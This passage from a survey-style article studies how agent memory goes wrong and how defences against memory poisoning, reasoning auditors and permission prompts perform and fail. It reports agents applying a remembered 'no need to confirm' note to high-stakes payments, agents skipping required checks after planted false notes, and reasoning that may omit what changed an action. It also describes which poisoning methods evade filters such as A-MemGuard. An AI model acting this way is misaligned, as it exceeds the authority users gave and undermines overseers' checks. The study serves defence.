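Some systems look for evidence in the agent's surroundings instead. *Grounding Agent Memory* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that runs after each task. It proposes a memory, then tests it with read-only tools, for instance by checking whether a pattern in one part of a database holds in another. It can then store, narrow or drop the memory. On database questions, the main agent passed 39% with no memory, 70% with ordinary memory and 73% with the extra checks. These results are too uncertain to show whether the checks improved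 on ordinary memory, and the study measured accuracy and cost, not safety. Read-only access is a sensible limit because some claims are dangerous to test directly, such as whether two chemicals react.

*COUNTERMEM* (2026) stores a tested correction together with the conditions under which it applies. If an agent leaves out 18-year-olds when searching for people aged "at least 18", the entry records the fix and that it applies when the search must include the boundary age. A later search for people "strictly above 18" can then still leave out 18-year-olds.

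### When a narrower rule still spreads

A system can apply a lesson more widely than its wording allows. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the situations a note covers from those in which the agent acts on it. In the tests, a user told an agent during a minor coding chore that it didn't need to ask for confirmation, and the agent saved a note about this. The researchers then gave the agent high-stakes tasks, such as approving a large payment run, where it should have checked with the user or looked more closely first.

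A model judge rated how broad each note was, on a scale from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions. Agents acted unsafely in 86.0% of tests with the broadest notes and in 79.1% with notes at the middle of the scale or below. Even the original conversation, with all its context, raised the rate of unsafe actions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 from under 1% to between 10% and 60%, depending on the tasks. Claude Fable 5, a newer model and the strongest in the study, acted unsafely in only about 5% of the tests where it had notes and should have asked the user.

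Liang and colleagues conclude that testing any remedy requires checking what the agent does as well as reading its notes. A system that narrows a rule should therefore rerun the dangerous cases with the new wording, as Tang and colleagues' system does. Liang and colleagues also suggest asking the user before a remembered preference leads to an irreversible action.

Narrowing the rule still makes an audit easier, because a reasoning chain that applies it to bleach then needs an extra line, such as "what works for washing-up liquid and vinegar also works for bleach and an ammonia-based cleaner". A check of each step can reject that line if the system writes it down.

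## Can a model audit the reasoning automatically?

TeachMe relied on its users to spot false premises, because the model itself treated them as true. Few people would check every line an assistant writes, so researchers have built systems to do it automatically. ReasoningShield rates how dangerous a model's reasoning is. A-MemGuard compares the lines of reasoning that different memory entries lead to and ignores entries that disagree with the rest.

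### Rating the risk of a reasoning chain

In *Reasoning Shield*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, to audit reasoning. Each one reads a question and the reasoning another model wrote in response, analyses the steps and gives one of three labels.

| Label | What the reasoning does |
|---|---|
| 0: safe | Deals with a harmless question, refuses a harmful one or is irrelevant |
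| 0.5: potentially harmful | Hints at a harmful method without enough detail to carry it out |
| 1: harmful | Gives details that someone could act on |

The middle label lets each operator decide whether to block borderline cases. The auditor also covers ten categories of risk, including violence, cybersecurity, misinformation and economic harm.

The training data consisted of 7,000 questions with reasoning from four open models. Three language models voted on each label, and human experts decided when all three disagreed. The auditor learned first from the examples with unanimous votes and then from the disputed ones. People labelled all 2,200 test examples, some of which came from commercial models not represented in the training data.

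The larger auditor had an F1 score of 91.8%. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of flagged items that are really harmful, with the true positive rate $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

An auditor that flags 100 chains, 90 of them harmful, and misses another 10 harmful ones has an F1 of 90%. ReasoningShield beat GPT-4o by 15.8% and LlamaGuard-4, a filter designed for questions and answers, by 35.6%.

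Older filters do worse on reasoning than on answers. In a pilot study with 800 examples of each, WildGuard's F1 on text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 53.9% for answers and 21.4% for reasoning. Reasoning is longer and often changes direction, so a dangerous step can appear in the middle of a chain that ends with a safe conclusion.

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a later auditor, *GuardTrace-VL*, on 9,862 examples to check the question, any images, the reasoning and the answer together. In one case, a model's reasoning explained how to get into a locked electrical box, but its answer recommended calling a professional. A filter that checked only the answer would miss the danger, and one that checked only text could not identify the box. A text-only filter also could not identify two cleaning products if a user photographed them instead of naming them. GuardTrace-VL's F1 was 93.1%, but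 it was measured on a different test set from ReasoningShield's, so it does not show that GuardTrace-VL is better.

These auditors mainly look for reasoning that would help someone do harm, so they are poorly suited to catching an honest user's bad rule. "What would clean my bathroom better?" is a harmless question, and ReasoningShield's definition of "safe" includes reasoning about harmless questions. The auditor might still detect that mixing bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner gives off toxic gas, but none of its ten categories covers household accidents. It also does not receive the memory entry separately, so even a correct warning would not identify the cleaning rule as the cause.

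### Comparing several lines of reasoning

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) checks the memory entries themselves. It retrieves several entries, four by default, and has the model write a separate line of reasoning from each. A model judge then writes a consensus plan based on the most common or coherent reasoning, and decides whether each line is consistent with the plan. The agent answers using only the entries whose lines of reasoning pass.

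Suppose a user has bleach and an ammonia-based cleaner and asks for something stronger for the bathroom. The system retrieves these four entries:

| Stored entry | Line of reasoning | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing two cleaning products gives a stronger cleaner | The user has two cleaning products | Mix them |
| The bleach label says not to mix it with other cleaners | One of the two products is bleach | Use one product alone |
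| Bleach on its own removed the mould around the bath | The user has bleach | Use bleach alone |
| The ammonia-based cleaner removed soap scum by itself | The user has that cleaner | Use that cleaner alone |

The consensus plan is to use one product alone. The reasoning based on the cleaning rule conflicts with this, so the agent ignores the rule when it answers. A-MemGuard then stores the rejected reasoning, "two products, so mix them", as a lesson in a separate memory. Before the agent acts on a later request, A-MemGuard compares the agent's plan with these lessons. If one is similar, the agent has to reconsider.

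This catches what a write-time filter missed, because the comparison happens after the two products are known. It also works without a written policy about bleach.

Wei and colleagues tested A-MemGuard on a medical-records agent whose memory an attacker had poisoned. Without a defence, the attack always succeeded. With A-MemGuard, poisoned entries got through retrieval in at most about 2% of cases, which matches the claim that it cuts attack success by more than 95%. But the agent still finished the task as the attacker wanted in 6% to 36% of cases, depending on the model and the search method.

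In the setup where the attack succeeded 36% of the time, removing the lessons raised the rate to 41%, and removing both the lessons and the comparison raised it to 71%. The comparison therefore provided most of the protection. The attack's success rate also fell as the number of entries to compare grew, from 42% with two entries to 28% with six and 4% with eight.

Wei and colleagues explain this by arguing that harmful entries lead to unusual reasoning. They extracted relationships between people, objects and actions from harmless and malicious records, and found that less than 1% of the relationships appeared in both. However, two sets of harmless records might also share few relationships, since each record describes different people and objects. A fairer test would compare the overlap between harmless and malicious records with the overlap between two sets of harmless records.

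### When agreement misleads

A single entry's reasoning can't be checked for agreement, because there is no other entry to compare it with. Taught knowledge often has only one entry on a topic. The manager's remark may be the only entry about closing times, and the cleaning rule may be the only household tip. Two entries that disagree are little better, because neither has a majority.

Agreement among retrieved entries is misleading when most of them are false. Wei and colleagues assume that most of the memory is sound, but the method works only if most of the *retrieved* entries are sound. Suppose a memory has 1,000 entries, and three of them claim in different words that paracetamol is safe at any dose. Only 0.3% of the memory is false, but a question about paracetamol could retrieve all three along with one correct dose limit, and the consensus would favour the false claim. A capable judge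 might still reject it, but only by using its own medical knowledge.

In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das suggest examining metadata, the information stored about an entry rather than its content. Coordinated false entries can have unusual metadata even if their text looks ordinary. The check is less likely to help when one honest user has repeated the same mistake on three different days.

The entry that conflicts with the others can also be the correct one. For example, an agent's memory might record that the office closes at 5 on Fridays, that last Friday's courier came at 4 and that Friday meetings can run until 5. The manager then adds that the office now closes at 4. When someone asks for a Friday courier, the three older entries support a 4 o'clock collection and only the new one supports 3 o'clock. A-MemGuard would ignore the correction and store the reasoning based on it as a mistake,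 so the agent might later question a correct booking.

### An independent test

*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested A-MemGuard on harm that arises while an agent turns experiences into memory. Its benchmark has 1,016 cases, each with a clean and a poisoned version. It covers five kinds of interference, three of which involve no false records. Those three change the situations the agent's experiences come from, which experiences it keeps, or the order in which it merges them.

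The table shows how often the poisoned memory led the agent to the wrong choice. It counts only questions that the agent got right both with no memory and with a clean memory.

| Interference | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: no defence | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: A-MemGuard | Claude Sonnet 5: no defence | Claude Sonnet 5: A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a bad rule directly | 31.7% | 31.7% | 20.4% | 20.4% |
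| Adding fabricated experiences | 66.2% | 63.9% | 19.1% | 30.7% |
| Making a local lesson look general | 70.4% | 66.1% | 46.9% | 46.3% |
| Choosing which experiences to keep | 68.9% | 69.9% | 52.4% | 55.4% |
| Changing the order | 56.8% | 21.4% | 37.1% | 14.2% |
| Average | 58.8% | 50.6% | 35.2% | 33.4% |

The only large improvement was against changes of order. A-MemGuard had no effect on a bad rule written directly, because the software skipped the comparison when there was only one entry. On Claude Sonnet 5, it made fabricated experiences considerably more harmful.

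The third row is closest to the cleaning rule. In one example, an agent learns from a case where merging two customer-support tickets worked, then merges tickets that nobody has shown to be related. With the poisoned memory and no defence, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose correctly in 99.4% of cases within the lesson's original scope but in 26.7% of cases outside it. A-MemGuard barely reduced this kind of error on either model. If every stored experience supports the same broad lesson, no line of reasoning will contradict it.

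A-MemGuard also quarantined more records from clean histories than from poisoned ones. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it quarantined 46% of the records in the clean version of the local-lesson cases and 18% in the poisoned version. Real experience varies and so leads to different lines of reasoning, while a poisoned history can be perfectly consistent.

Pan and colleagues had to adapt A-MemGuard because it expects separate entries, while their agents merge experiences into one written policy. They also used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, as the judge, and a stronger one would probably do better. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard stopped half of the successful attacks on GPT-5.6-terra but less than a fifth of those on GPT-4o-mini. Even a better judge could not compare an entry with others when the memory contains no others.

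### Records of things that never happened

An agent may store its reasoning as well as its conclusions, and the stored reasoning can describe events that never happened. For example, a note may record that the agent checked a medicine against a dose reference when it never did. The agent could have written the note by mistake, or an attacker could have planted it. False reasoning records can mislead auditors as well as agents.

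Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, check such notes against a separate log of what the agent did. Only the trusted code that carries out actions can write to the log. Each log entry ends with a code calculated from its contents, the previous entry's code and a secret key $k$:

$$m_i = \text{HMAC}_k(a_i \,\|\, x_i \,\|\, s_i \,\|\, m_{i-1})$$

Here $a_i$ is the action, $x_i$ is what the action was about, $s_i$ is the step number and $\|$ means joining the values. HMAC is a standard calculation that nobody can reproduce without the key, so tampering is detectable, as with signed entries.

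Suppose an assistant must check every medicine before adding it to the father's timetable. A note in memory indicates that it has already checked the tablets and the cold-and-flu sachets, so the assistant proposes to skip the check. The system first confirms that the log is intact, then searches it for a check of each medicine. If it finds one for the tablets but none for the sachets, the assistant has to check the sachets, however the note is worded.

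Rahman and Kim tested this with agents that added medical records, answered questions or completed purchases. They planted false notes that avoided suspicious wording, and ran 300 trials on each of three models. Without a defence, agents skipped a required check in 98% of trials on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and in 44% on Llama 3.1 8B. With the log, no attack succeeded on any model. The system also never blocked an agent from skipping a check that the agent had actually done.

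None of the other defences both stopped the attacks and kept the memory useful. Signed entries gave no protection because the false notes came through a component with permission to sign. A filter that looked for entries unlike the agent's usual notes still let 85% of attacks succeed on both GPT models. This filter compared words rather than lines of reasoning, so it was not a direct test of A-MemGuard. Repeating every check stopped all the attacks but left no reason to remember earlier checks.

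All three models are old, but the result should carry over to newer ones because the log does not depend on the model's judgement. However, the log protects only the decisions that developers have connected to it, and anyone who obtains the key can forge entries. A check also remains valid indefinitely, even if the medicine's ingredients later change, unless the developer adds an expiry date.

The log shows that a check ran, but not whether it was done well. In the published design, each entry records the action and its subject but not the result, so a check that found a problem would look the same as one that found none. The log also contains nothing that could verify statements about the world, such as when the office closes, whether paracetamol is safe at any dose, or what happens when someone mixes two products.

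### Does the reasoning show what drove the answer?

A reasoning chain may describe only real events and still leave out what changed the model's answer. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what caused the answer. If the reasoning isn't faithful, an auditor can approve every line and still miss the cause of a dangerous answer.

Recent tests of memory attacks give indirect evidence that an agent's reasoning can look unaffected even when the attack changes the outcome. In *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured attack success separately at the reasoning stage and at the end of the task. One test applied four existing defences, including A-MemGuard, to a medical-records agent running on GPT-5.4-mini. With each defence, the attack success rate was 0% at the reasoning stage but between 12% and 38% at the end of the task.

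On a question-answering task with one of those defences, the rate instead fell from 91% at the reasoning stage to 40% at the end. Auditing the reasoning alone would therefore miss some harmful outcomes and flag some cases that turned out harmless.

Wei and colleagues found a smaller mismatch when they removed A-MemGuard's lessons. Attack success in the agent's reasoning fell slightly, from 12.8% to 11.3%, but attack success at the end of the task rose from 36.2% to 40.6%. They note that the reasoning looked cleaner even though the defence was weaker.

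These experiments did not directly test whether the reasoning was faithful. The medical-records agent writes database code after it reasons, so the attack may have taken effect while the agent was writing the code, and the earlier reasoning may have been accurate. An auditor therefore has to check the final action as well as the reasoning.

The action a memory recommends also predicts the agent's behavior only imperfectly. Pan and colleagues had a model read each poisoned memory and identify the action it recommended. When the model identified the harmful action, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took that action in 84% to 92% of cases, depending on the kind of interference. The agent still took the harmful action in 3% to 37% of cases where the model did not identify it as the recommendation. The memory may have influenced the agent in ways its wording did not make obvious, or the model that read it may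 have misjudged some cases.

A better test is to remove an entry and run the request again, as in the MemPoison experiments. If the answer changes but the original reasoning never mentioned that entry, the reasoning left out something that affected the answer. The test is especially relevant to A-MemGuard, where the model writes separate lines of reasoning for the audit. These show what each entry suggests, but not which entry influenced the agent's actual answer.

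### Repairing the memory

If the assistant ignores a bad entry in one answer after an audit finds it, the entry can still affect the next answer. Deleting the entry prevents this but may leave copies of its content elsewhere. For example, deleting the cleaning rule would not change the weekly cleaning plan the assistant might already have based on it, a saved shopping list for the mixture, or a note about the household that summarised both.

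Bad entries can also lead to more bad entries. Liu and colleagues describe a loop in which an agent takes a harmful action, nobody objects, and the agent saves the action as a success. The agent then uses that record as an example in later tasks, even if someone has deleted the original entry.

To find these later entries, the system needs a record of what each one came from. *SAFE-Mem* describes a memory that links every stored claim to its sources. In a memory like this, a repair could work as follows:

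1. Stop the agent from using the bad entry.
2. Find every entry that lists it as a source, then every entry that lists one of those, until there are no more.
3. Delete the entries that have no other support.
4. Rewrite the rest from their remaining sources.

For the cleaning rule, the system would delete the shopping list and rewrite the weekly plan without the mixture, keeping other tasks such as putting the bins out on Tuesday. If A-MemGuard had wrongly rejected a correction and stored a lesson from it, the repair would also have to remove that lesson. Otherwise, the agent would keep flagging the right answer as a possible mistake.

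As with MemLineage, this works only where the system has recorded the links. A search for similar wording might find some unlinked copies, and the removal test could show whether they still affect the answer. A log of which tasks used an entry would also show where to look for damage.

### Fading out suspect entries

Liu and colleagues built a repair system called DREAM that gradually reduces the influence of suspect entries instead of deleting them. Each entry's retrieval score is its similarity to the question multiplied by a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. To find suspect entries, DREAM adds a little random noise to the list of numbers that represents each entry's meaning, then measures how stable the entry's position is. It flags entries that are much less stable than average.

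In each round of repair, a suspect entry's weight falls according to

$$w(t+1) = w(t)\,e^{-\lambda}$$

The decay rate $\lambda$ is higher for more suspicious entries and lower for entries that have been useful. If $\lambda$ stays at 0.8, an entry that starts with a weight of 1 falls to about 0.09 after three rounds. With a similarity of 0.9, its retrieval score is then only 0.08, so a sound entry with full weight outranks it even at a similarity of 0.5.

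The table shows how often planted attacks succeeded by the end of the task and how accurately the agents answered ordinary questions. The agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini. eICU, like MIMIC-III, is a set of intensive-care records, and StrategyQA is a set of general-knowledge questions.

| Test | Attacks: no defence | Attacks: A-MemGuard | Attacks: DREAM | Accuracy: no defence | Accuracy: A-MemGuard | Accuracy: DREAM |
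|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | 100% | 65.2% | 2.1% | 70.8% | 73.9% | 85.0% |
| MIMIC-III | 100% | 12.1% | 0% | 54.6% | 53.9% | 62.3% |
| StrategyQA | 60% | 7.0% | 0% | 26.2% | 47.0% | 61.2% |

DREAM also used 37.7% less text than A-MemGuard and ran about twice as fast, because it does much of its work between tasks. But a model judge that inspected the retrieved entries did better when attackers poisoned memory through ordinary-looking questions on StrategyQA. With GPT-5.4-mini, the judge stopped every attack, while 12% still succeeded against DREAM.

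Fading an entry is easier to reverse than deleting it, which is useful when the audit was wrong. But the entry remains in memory, and an agent that always retrieves a fixed number of entries may still use it if memory holds little else on the subject. DREAM also doesn't trace what the agent derived from a bad entry, so a summary based on the cleaning rule would keep its full weight unless it looked suspicious too.

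Like A-MemGuard, DREAM assumes that only a small share of entries are bad. Its stability score measures how an entry's numbers respond to noise, not whether the entry is true or safe. An attacker's optimised text may stand out on that measure, but an honest user's plain sentence probably won't. The cleaning rule could gain influence, because DREAM raises the weight of stable entries that have proved useful, and the rule produces good advice each time someone asks about washing-up liquid and vinegar.

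## What do filters cost when nobody is attacking?

Almost everything that a memory filter checks is harmless, so even a small false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. PromptArmor, the best-balanced detector in Dash and colleagues' tests, caught 67.67% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. Suppose that 1 entry in 1,000 is bad. Out of 100,000 entries, 100 are bad and 99,900 are good. A filter with PromptArmor's rates catches about 68 of the bad ones and wrongly flags 999 of the good ones, so the share of its alarms that are right is

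$$\frac{67.67}{67.67 + 999} \approx 6.3\%$$

The result depends heavily on how common bad entries are. This table applies the same two rates to 100,000 entries.

| Bad entries | Bad entries caught | Good entries flagged | Alarms that are right | Good entries flagged per bad one caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 68 | 999 | 6.3% | 14.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 677 | 990 | 40.6% | 1.5 |
| 1 in 20 | 3,384 | 950 | 78.1% | 0.3 |

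If 1 in 1,000 entries is bad, a filter that rejects whatever it flags is worth having only if a bad entry does more harm than losing about 15 good ones. That is plausible for false medicine doses but not for wrong closing times.

Catching all 100 bad entries would raise the share of correct alarms only from 6.3% to 9.1%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.07%. PromptArmor's 1% false positive rate is probably based on only three false alarms, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.9%. The share of correct alarms would be 25% at the lower rate and 2% at the higher one.

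Some detectors raise many more false alarms. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, tested one that raises an alarm when an agent looks something up in memory and then sends a message. Many attacks that leak data follow this sequence, but so does an assistant that looks up a colleague's address and emails them. The false positive rate was between 24.7% and 57.6%, so if 1 case in 100 were an attack, at most 3.85% of the alarms would be for real attacks. A separate check on the recipient flagged all 129 legitimate business emails to outside addresses. Combining the two checks still flagged 45%.

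### Four defences and no attacks

The number of false alarms doesn't show how much they affect an assistant's answers. Bhowmik (2026) measured this in *The Price of Safety* by running four defences on ordinary conversations without attacks. The agent used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and stored its memories in Mem0. It processed the first 150 messages of five long conversations from LoCoMo, a standard memory benchmark, then answered 255 questions about them. The conversations didn't contain answers to 55 of the questions, so the agent should have declined to answer those.

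Bhowmik ran each of the four defences, and all four together, three times on every conversation and compared the results with runs that had no defence. The table shows the change in accuracy on the 200 answerable questions.

| Defence | How it works | What it removed | Change in accuracy | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Searches each message for injection phrases | 0 of 2,250 messages | +0.7 points | 0% |
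| Provenance check | Blocks messages that did not come from the user | 0 of 2,250 messages | +0.8 points | 0% |
| Write-time model check | Asks a model whether each message is suspicious | 9 of 2,250 messages | +4.7 points | 1.5% |
| Read-time model check | Asks a model whether to trust each retrieved memory | 169 of 7,650 memories | +0.6 points | 3.0% |
| All four | | 9 messages and 101 memories | +4.7 points | 4.5% |

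Tokens are the small chunks of text that models process and providers charge for. None of the defences caused a detectable loss of accuracy, and running all four cost little more than running the two model checks separately.

The gain of 4.7 points is probably not a benefit of filtering. The write-time check blocked the same three messages in every run, and each block changed what Mem0 extracted from later messages, so the agent answered from a different set of memories. Such differences can change the score a lot by chance. The provenance check blocked nothing, yet accuracy on one conversation was 9 points higher with it than without.

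An earlier version of the study reported that the read-time check lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Bhowmik later found that the answers in those runs came from a different model, GPT-4o-mini. Changing the model accounted for 2.9 of the 4.4 points, and the remaining 1.5 points were too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

### Why accuracy hides the missing memories

The read-time check withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. An annotator judged whether 50 of the removals were justified, without knowing how they had affected the answers. Bhowmik decided the four cases the annotator was unsure about. They found 48 of the 50 removals unjustified.

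Of those 48 memories, 22 had nothing to do with the question. The other 26 were relevant, but the agent went from a correct answer without the filter to a wrong answer with it in only three cases. It retrieved ten memories for each question, and the remaining ones were probably often enough to answer it.

The experiment could also have missed a small loss in accuracy. If 3 in every 50 removals spoiled an answer, the 169 removals would have spoiled about ten of the 765 answers, or 1.3%. That is smaller than the uncertainty in the measured change in accuracy, which is about three points in either direction.

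Average accuracy also gives every question the same weight. If the check withholds the entry about the father's cold-and-flu sachets, the assistant can still correctly answer questions about his appointments, his tablets and his favourite meals. But if the user asks whether he can take another dose of paracetamol, the assistant will leave out the two grams a day he gets from the sachets.

### Judging a sentence without its source

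The read-time check removed 2.2% of the memories it judged, while the write-time check blocked 0.4% of messages. Both used the same model, but with different inputs. The write-time input contained a whole message and the speaker's name. The read-time input contained one short extracted sentence, without the original message or the user's question, and a warning that some memories might be planted.

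A judge has little basis for assessing an extracted claim such as "The office closes at 5 on Fridays." In the original message, the manager may have mentioned the closing time while explaining why a delivery had failed, which would make the claim more believable, but extraction removes that explanation. The judge then has to assess the claim without it, after a warning that encourages suspicion.

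The read-time check also repeats its mistakes, because it re-evaluates a memory each time the agent retrieves it. On average, it removed each rejected memory 2.4 times.

Bhowmik suggests giving the check both the question and the original message, but has not tested this. Doing so would use more tokens and require the system to keep the original messages. The two checks also had different instructions, so it is unclear from the experiment how much of the difference came from the missing context.

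### What ordinary chat leaves out

The results come from only five conversations and one small model. LoCoMo also consists of everyday chat, with few corrections or taught rules. Corrections and rules are more likely to trigger a filter than a remark about someone's holiday, because corrections contradict existing entries and rules are instructions to the system. The false positive rate on taught knowledge could therefore be much higher.

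The provenance check could never have blocked anything, because LoCoMo does not record where messages come from and the software treated them all as the user's. It caused no losses in this test, but that is not evidence of how provenance checks would perform in real use. Karunanidhi's stronger provenance setting is a better indication of the risk, because it nearly wiped out accuracy when the right answers came from untrusted sources. Karunanidhi estimates that this setting would lose about 10% of the answers if 10% of the evidence an assistant needs arrives through untrusted channels.

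False alarms can do more damage when an agent carries out tasks than when it answers questions. Bhowmik cites an earlier test in which an injection detector's false positives cut GPT-4o's success rate on ordinary tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

### Who gets blocked

A filter with a low average false positive rate can still block many good entries from a few users. Suppose it blocks 43% of the good entries from 2% of users and 0.15% of those from everyone else. If everyone writes the same number of entries, the overall false positive rate is 1%.

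The 43% is realistic for some detectors. Karunanidhi tested two such detectors on harmless sentences containing words common in attacks, and each flagged 42.8% of them, compared with about 4% of ordinary text. Someone who works in computer security would use such words often. Two language models acting as judges flagged about 4% of the same sentences, so the problem is avoidable.

Even when a filter wrongly refuses very few exchanges overall, those refusals can be concentrated in one kind of conversation. When Karunanidhi loaded ordinary chat histories into Aegis, its write-time screen refused 109 of 124,462 exchanges. All 109 came from conversations about configuring software, and the screen wrongly flagged them as containing leaked passwords. The same screen later accepted all 360 false statements that Karunanidhi planted.

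Experts who correct the system are at particular risk of having their input wrongly rejected. A pharmacist who reports a change in dosing guidance may contradict both the stored entries and what the model learned in training, while someone who repeats the outdated advice contradicts neither. A filter that also scores users, as in SafetyMix, could make this worse, because an expert who speaks up only when the system is wrong could look like a troll.

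People with unusual circumstances have a similar problem. Doctors advise some people with Addison's disease, a hormone disorder, to eat extra salt. "I need extra salt" is useful to an assistant that plans their meals, but a model judge might reject it because it contradicts the usual health advice. The user may find out only when the assistant keeps suggesting low-salt recipes.

Other safety filters already treat some groups worse. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested three guardrail models, which screen text for harmful content, on sentences from the web that at least one simpler filter had flagged. All three flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people. For Qwen3Guard, the rates were 68.3% and 43.6%. In a smaller sample, two annotators would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged, but that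 sample deliberately included many cases on which the filters disagreed.

Dialect can also affect how often a filter blocks harmless requests. *Not Safe for All* (2026) found that one filter for image prompts blocked such requests 28 percentage points more often when they were written in Chicano English than in standard American English. Neither study tested memory filters, but a developer could easily use a guardrail model as one.

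### What a confirmation request costs

Asking the user about doubtful entries instead of rejecting them protects good entries, but the number of questions depends on what triggers them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that ChatGPT saved 96% of 2,050 memories without an explicit request, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found the same for 95% of 7,051 memory updates. If the filter asked about every unprompted save, users would get about 20 questions for each memory they had asked ChatGPT to save.

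*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives an idea of how long each request might take. People without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day and had to approve or deny each of its 18 actions. This took 142 seconds on average, or about 8 seconds per action.

Suppose an assistant saves ten entries a day and 1 in 1,000 is bad. At that speed, confirming every unprompted save would take the user nearly eight hours a year. If the user confirmed only the entries flagged by a filter with PromptArmor's rates, it would take about five minutes a year, spread over 39 requests. Two or three of those requests would be for bad entries, and the user would have to notice them among the harmless ones.

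People who are asked to approve an AI system's actions often miss the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the programming agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But an experiment with 1,053 paid testers replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

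An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to support making that check the default. The testers were also not risking their own work, so they may have been less careful than usual. The fall over a session is still good evidence that repetition wears people down.

Yan's participants did better, but they still approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. Some of those approvals were reasonable, since most people were happy for the assistant to call the airport and confirm a flight. Excluding that action, they approved 32%.

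Reducing the number of requests did not make people more careful. Yan had another group set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action. This group chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and saw 11 requests on average instead of 18, but still approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. The comparison is imperfect because people who had forbidden a type of action never saw requests for it.

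People also tend to stop checking when requests are unclear or too numerous. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the action would do. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer only one alternative to checking each request, an automatic reviewer that users can barely control.

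All of this evidence concerns actions rather than memories. The manager can judge a request to remember that the office closes at 5 on Fridays much more easily than a line of code. But users also need to know what saving an entry does. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 people, some of whom believed that memory lasted only for one conversation. One was unsure whether the feature existed. Someone who expects an entry to disappear when the chat ends has little reason to check it carefully.

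A system also shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, and concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue. If an assistant responds to a run of quick approvals by saving "the user doesn't need to confirm new memories", it removes the check when the user may have stopped paying attention.

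Grouping requests might help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. This may partly be because plans need changing more often, but users also see several steps together in a plan, along with their purpose. An assistant could similarly present a week's doubtful entries in one short list, with the original message beside each. It would have to quarantine the entries until then, so a correct new closing time might be stored too late for Friday's courier.
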